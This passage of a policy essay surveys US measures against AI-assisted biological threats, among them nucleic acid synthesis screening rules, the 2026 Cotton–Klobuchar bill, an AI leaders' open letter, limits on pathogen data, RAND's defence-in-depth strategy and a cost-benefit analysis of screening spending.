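The concern long predates chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards. In October 2010, the US health department issued its own voluntary guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers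 of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. *Double-Edged DNA*, an article from the early debate, defended the voluntary approach on the grounds that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes.

Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KPBS (2019) that the cost of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening orders stayed roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee had to investigate every near-match. Screening therefore took up a growing share of the price, and because it was voluntary, a company could skip it and undercut the others. Gronvall wanted the government to require all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened.

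The White House adopted that idea in April 2024 with the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers' main obligations were to begin on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins guide *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a clear improvement. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers, who must use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The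 policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

The requirements take full effect in October 2027, but they apply only where there is federal money. Private laboratories and companies can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A future president could also withdraw the policy, since Congress has not made it law.

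### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to customers in the United States, regardless of who pays. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would verify their customers' identities and check orders against an official list, giving priority to sequences that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential.

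Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals with realistic but fake orders. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. To limit the burden on science, the bill would allow faster reviews for universities with a good record and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Its sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy, so the bill would also give the White House 90 days to review all federal biosecurity oversight and plan improvements. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), three specialists at the Federation of American Scientists, especially welcomed this part. They write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the country lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks.

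Neither the bill nor a House bill on the same subject had passed by 12 November 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that members introduced the House bill on 31 August and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

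A narrower proposal, *H.R. 3029* (2026), was on the House schedule for a vote in the week of 20 July. It would have NIST develop better screening tools and standards, at a cost of $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50.

### Why people who disagree about AI support screening

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signatories that week (NSCEB, 2026). They included Kevin Esvelt, who has long warned about engineered pandemics, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake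 Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

The signatories could agree partly because signing the letter required them to concede little. It describes the evidence on present dangers as "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The Senate bill doesn't mention AI, so supporters can explain it in their own way. *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the bill as a response to AI lowering barriers for malicious actors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says it would keep the United States ahead in biotechnology and make the country more resilient. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes an industry case for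 screening.

Sceptics have a particularly good reason to support the bill. If a lack of materials and skill stops attackers, it makes sense to guard the materials. Skill may also be the less reliable obstacle. Wrong advice from the models probably held back some beginners in Active Site's trial, and a later SecureBio and RAND study of the beginners' chats, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, supports this. Better models could correct that advice, but attackers would still have to obtain the DNA.

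Some supporters also have commercial reasons. Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA and already screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a sale, while a company that doesn't screen may win the business. A mandate would put the same burdens on his competitors. The Office of Senator Cotton lists Aclid, which sells screening software, among the bill's endorsers. AI companies would find the law easy to support because its duties fall on others. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. These interests make the long list of supporters weaker evidence for screening, though they don't make screening a bad idea.

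The agreement is also only partial. The letter calls for recordkeeping so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check, but the Senate bill as introduced does not explicitly require order records to be kept. The letter also encourages states to act, whereas Gammack fears that differing state laws, including one proposed in California, would be hard to administer.

Politicians who repeat the warning can also make the purpose of screening less clear. Ossoff (2026), a letter from Senator Jon Ossoff to the White House science office, quotes the signatories and then says that AI can now develop synthetic nucleic acid. AI can design a sequence, but a company or a machine still has to make the nucleic acid, and screening works at that step.

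### Restricting a narrow band of data

Screening is less effective against experts who might use AI to design something new. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would act at an earlier stage by restricting access to a narrow band of pathogen data. This fits the National Academies' finding that a shortage of good data limits what design tools can do with viruses. If new abilities depend on new datasets, controlling a few of the most sensitive datasets might delay the dangerous abilities without restricting most biological research.

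The main objection to restricting access is that open data has been very good for science. Guerra, who favours tiered access, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that biological data is open because people use it to make discoveries and save lives. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so new restrictions would mostly affect universities and research institutes. Guerra proposes funding large new collections of data for curing disease and letting only legitimate scientists use the parts most open to misuse.

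She cites human genome data as a precedent, since researchers already apply for access to it so that donors keep their privacy. This shows that scientists can accept an application process. The precedent is less reassuring about security, because someone could use one leaked copy of a dangerous dataset to train a model that anyone could then download. Restrictions would also achieve little for data that is already public or that another country continues to publish.

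Two of the framings conflict over data about dangerous viruses. People who fear expert misuse want to slow its spread, but people preparing for outbreaks want laboratories to share it within days. A sensible rule would have to lift the restrictions quickly in an emergency, and somebody would have to decide when an emergency had begun. Applying for access also takes time and staff, so the restrictions could unintentionally exclude a small laboratory in a poor country.

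### RAND's nine measures

Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards, so that no single failure can cause disaster. In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of this kind for AI and biology. Its nine measures fall into four groups, which RAND (2026) describes as follows.

| Aim | Number | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems |
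| Limit access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks |

RAND's strategy draws on most of the framings. Limits on information and materials are mainly meant to stop individuals with few resources. RAND expects well-funded groups and states to get around these limits, so it relies more on detection and deterrence against them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* lists among RAND's main conclusions a central system for combining information from companies, since each company sees only part of what a customer is doing. Such a system would also collect a great deal of information about innocent scientists,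 whose research can look odd to outsiders.

Whether safeguards fail for different reasons matters more than how many there are. Suppose three safeguards each stop half of all attackers. If they work independently, one attacker in eight gets past all three. But if the same skilled half can beat all three, the second and third add nothing. RAND's combination of physical, digital and medical measures makes sense because someone who can get round a chatbot's filters has no special ability to defeat a vaccine.

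RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) focuses its strategy on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. That means at least 70 million deaths, based on the count Guerra uses of about 7 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths. A government that considers such an event practically impossible could still want several of the nine measures for smaller outbreaks, but it would have less reason to pay for all of them.

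Several of the measures also lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Screening may spread abroad more easily than the others, because foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to sell to American customers. Hopkins thinks this requirement could achieve more than diplomacy, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

### What the US government has adopted

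The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen, and for the government to enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' promises. It also called for government testing of advanced AI models for national security risks. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that Biden and Trump had both already tied federal funding to screening by executive order. The policy of November 2026 carries out much of the plan's proposal on DNA.

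Other federal measures follow different framings. The White House policy on high-risk life-science research, issued in July 2026, draws more on the argument about laboratory accidents than on fear of chatbots. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, who says that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all.

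Members of Congress have also proposed bills that treat biotechnology as a contest between states. The Biotech Defense Act would have the Pentagon write a strategy against foreign adversaries' biological capabilities (Bergeson & Campbell, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*, 2026). Two bills from September would protect biotechnology and genetic data systems as critical infrastructure (The Legal 500, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). They aim to protect data from malicious outsiders, which is separate from deciding what scientists may publish.

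### Are some measures worth taking whatever the probability?

Supporters of screening often argue that it can go ahead before anyone settles how likely an attack is. CSIS calls its biosecurity recommendations "high-return, low-cost", and the open letter describes screening as one of the least disruptive measures available. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* traces a deliberate attack and a laboratory accident step by step and matches existing policy proposals to the steps. This supports a related point, that a measure that helps with both threats is useful even if one of them turns out to be small.

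Figures from the forecasts allow a rough check of the claim. Righetti's valuation comes to a little over $8 million per death, so NIST's $5 million a year for better screening standards would pay for itself by preventing an average of 0.6 deaths a year. The table shows what share of the total risk this spending would have to remove to break even, assuming that a man-made epidemic kills 100,000 people. The last column gives the share for a hypothetical programme costing $500 million a year.

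| Annual chance of an epidemic | Average deaths a year | Risk a $5 million programme must remove | Risk a $500 million programme must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | 12% | Impossible, over 100% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.06% | 6% |

The three probabilities are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study. The small programme looks worthwhile at the median and above. At the lower quartile, it would need to remove 12% of the risk to pay for itself, which would be hard to achieve with technical standards alone. The large programme might be justified at the median, but at the lower quartile it could not pay for itself even if it prevented every man-made epidemic. So "whatever the probability" is too strong even for cheap measures, and badly wrong for expensive ones.

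The calculation leaves out economic damage and the chance of a much deadlier epidemic, both of which strengthen the case for acting. It also counts only the government's costs. Suppliers would pay for software and staff, and would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. Fixed costs are hardest on small companies, which have fewer orders to spread them over. Rules that arrive before the guidance on how to follow them add to the burden. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that suppliers were about to face a new standard, based on what a sequence does rather than what it resembles, without the guidance officials had promised. This could happen again, because NIST's duties under the November policy depend on available funding.

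The case for preparedness depends less on estimates of the AI risk, since preparedness also helps against natural outbreaks. But it can cost far more than screening, and a finance ministry would still need to know how likely natural pandemics are.

A measure can also do harm. At a 1% annual risk, a data restriction that removed a tenth of the danger would save 100 lives a year on average. If it delayed vaccines or treatments enough to cause more than 100 deaths a year, it would do more harm than good, even though 1% is a fairly alarming estimate of the threat. Supporters of restrictions can reply that officials cannot recall data once they publish it, whereas they can still release data they have withheld. That is a good argument for a short delay while experts assess a new dataset, but a weaker one for keeping it closed for years.

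Finally, a measure that is worthwhile today may stop working. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that new laboratory techniques and AI agents already require changes to screening. They still think improved screening can work, but say that Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, would give up measures it has long championed if those measures became ineffective.

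Outsiders can judge progress against their targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the strategy behind these targets, estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. If that is right, a law that reached only half of them would impose most of the costs and bring much less than half the benefit. Congress could require independent testers to publish the overall results every year, without naming the companies that failed, and reconsider the law if suppliers kept missing the targets.
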